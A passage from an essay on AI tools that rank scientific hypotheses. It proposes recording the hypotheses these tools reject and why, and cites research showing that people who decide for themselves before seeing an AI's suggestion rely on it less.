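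Scientists should also be able to see rejected hypotheses, except dangerous ones, along with the stage at which each failed and why. The record that Zitnik proposes could include them with little extra work. If a drug is rejected as "already known" but a search finds no paper reporting it, the scientist has found both a fault in the filter and a candidate. James Evans's group also wants to change the systems' aims. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, which presents the study by Hao and colleagues, calls for AI that is tuned to surprise and can gather new kinds of observation, though it reports no test of such a system.

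The simplest remedy is for the scientist to write down which hypotheses she would test, and why, before opening the ranked list. This requires nothing from the developers. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested similar measures, including one that made people decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion. These measures reduced overreliance more than explanations did, although participants liked them less. Peltz took a similar approach in the liver study, where he chose two targets himself. Both failed, a useful finding that he could make only because he had chosen them.
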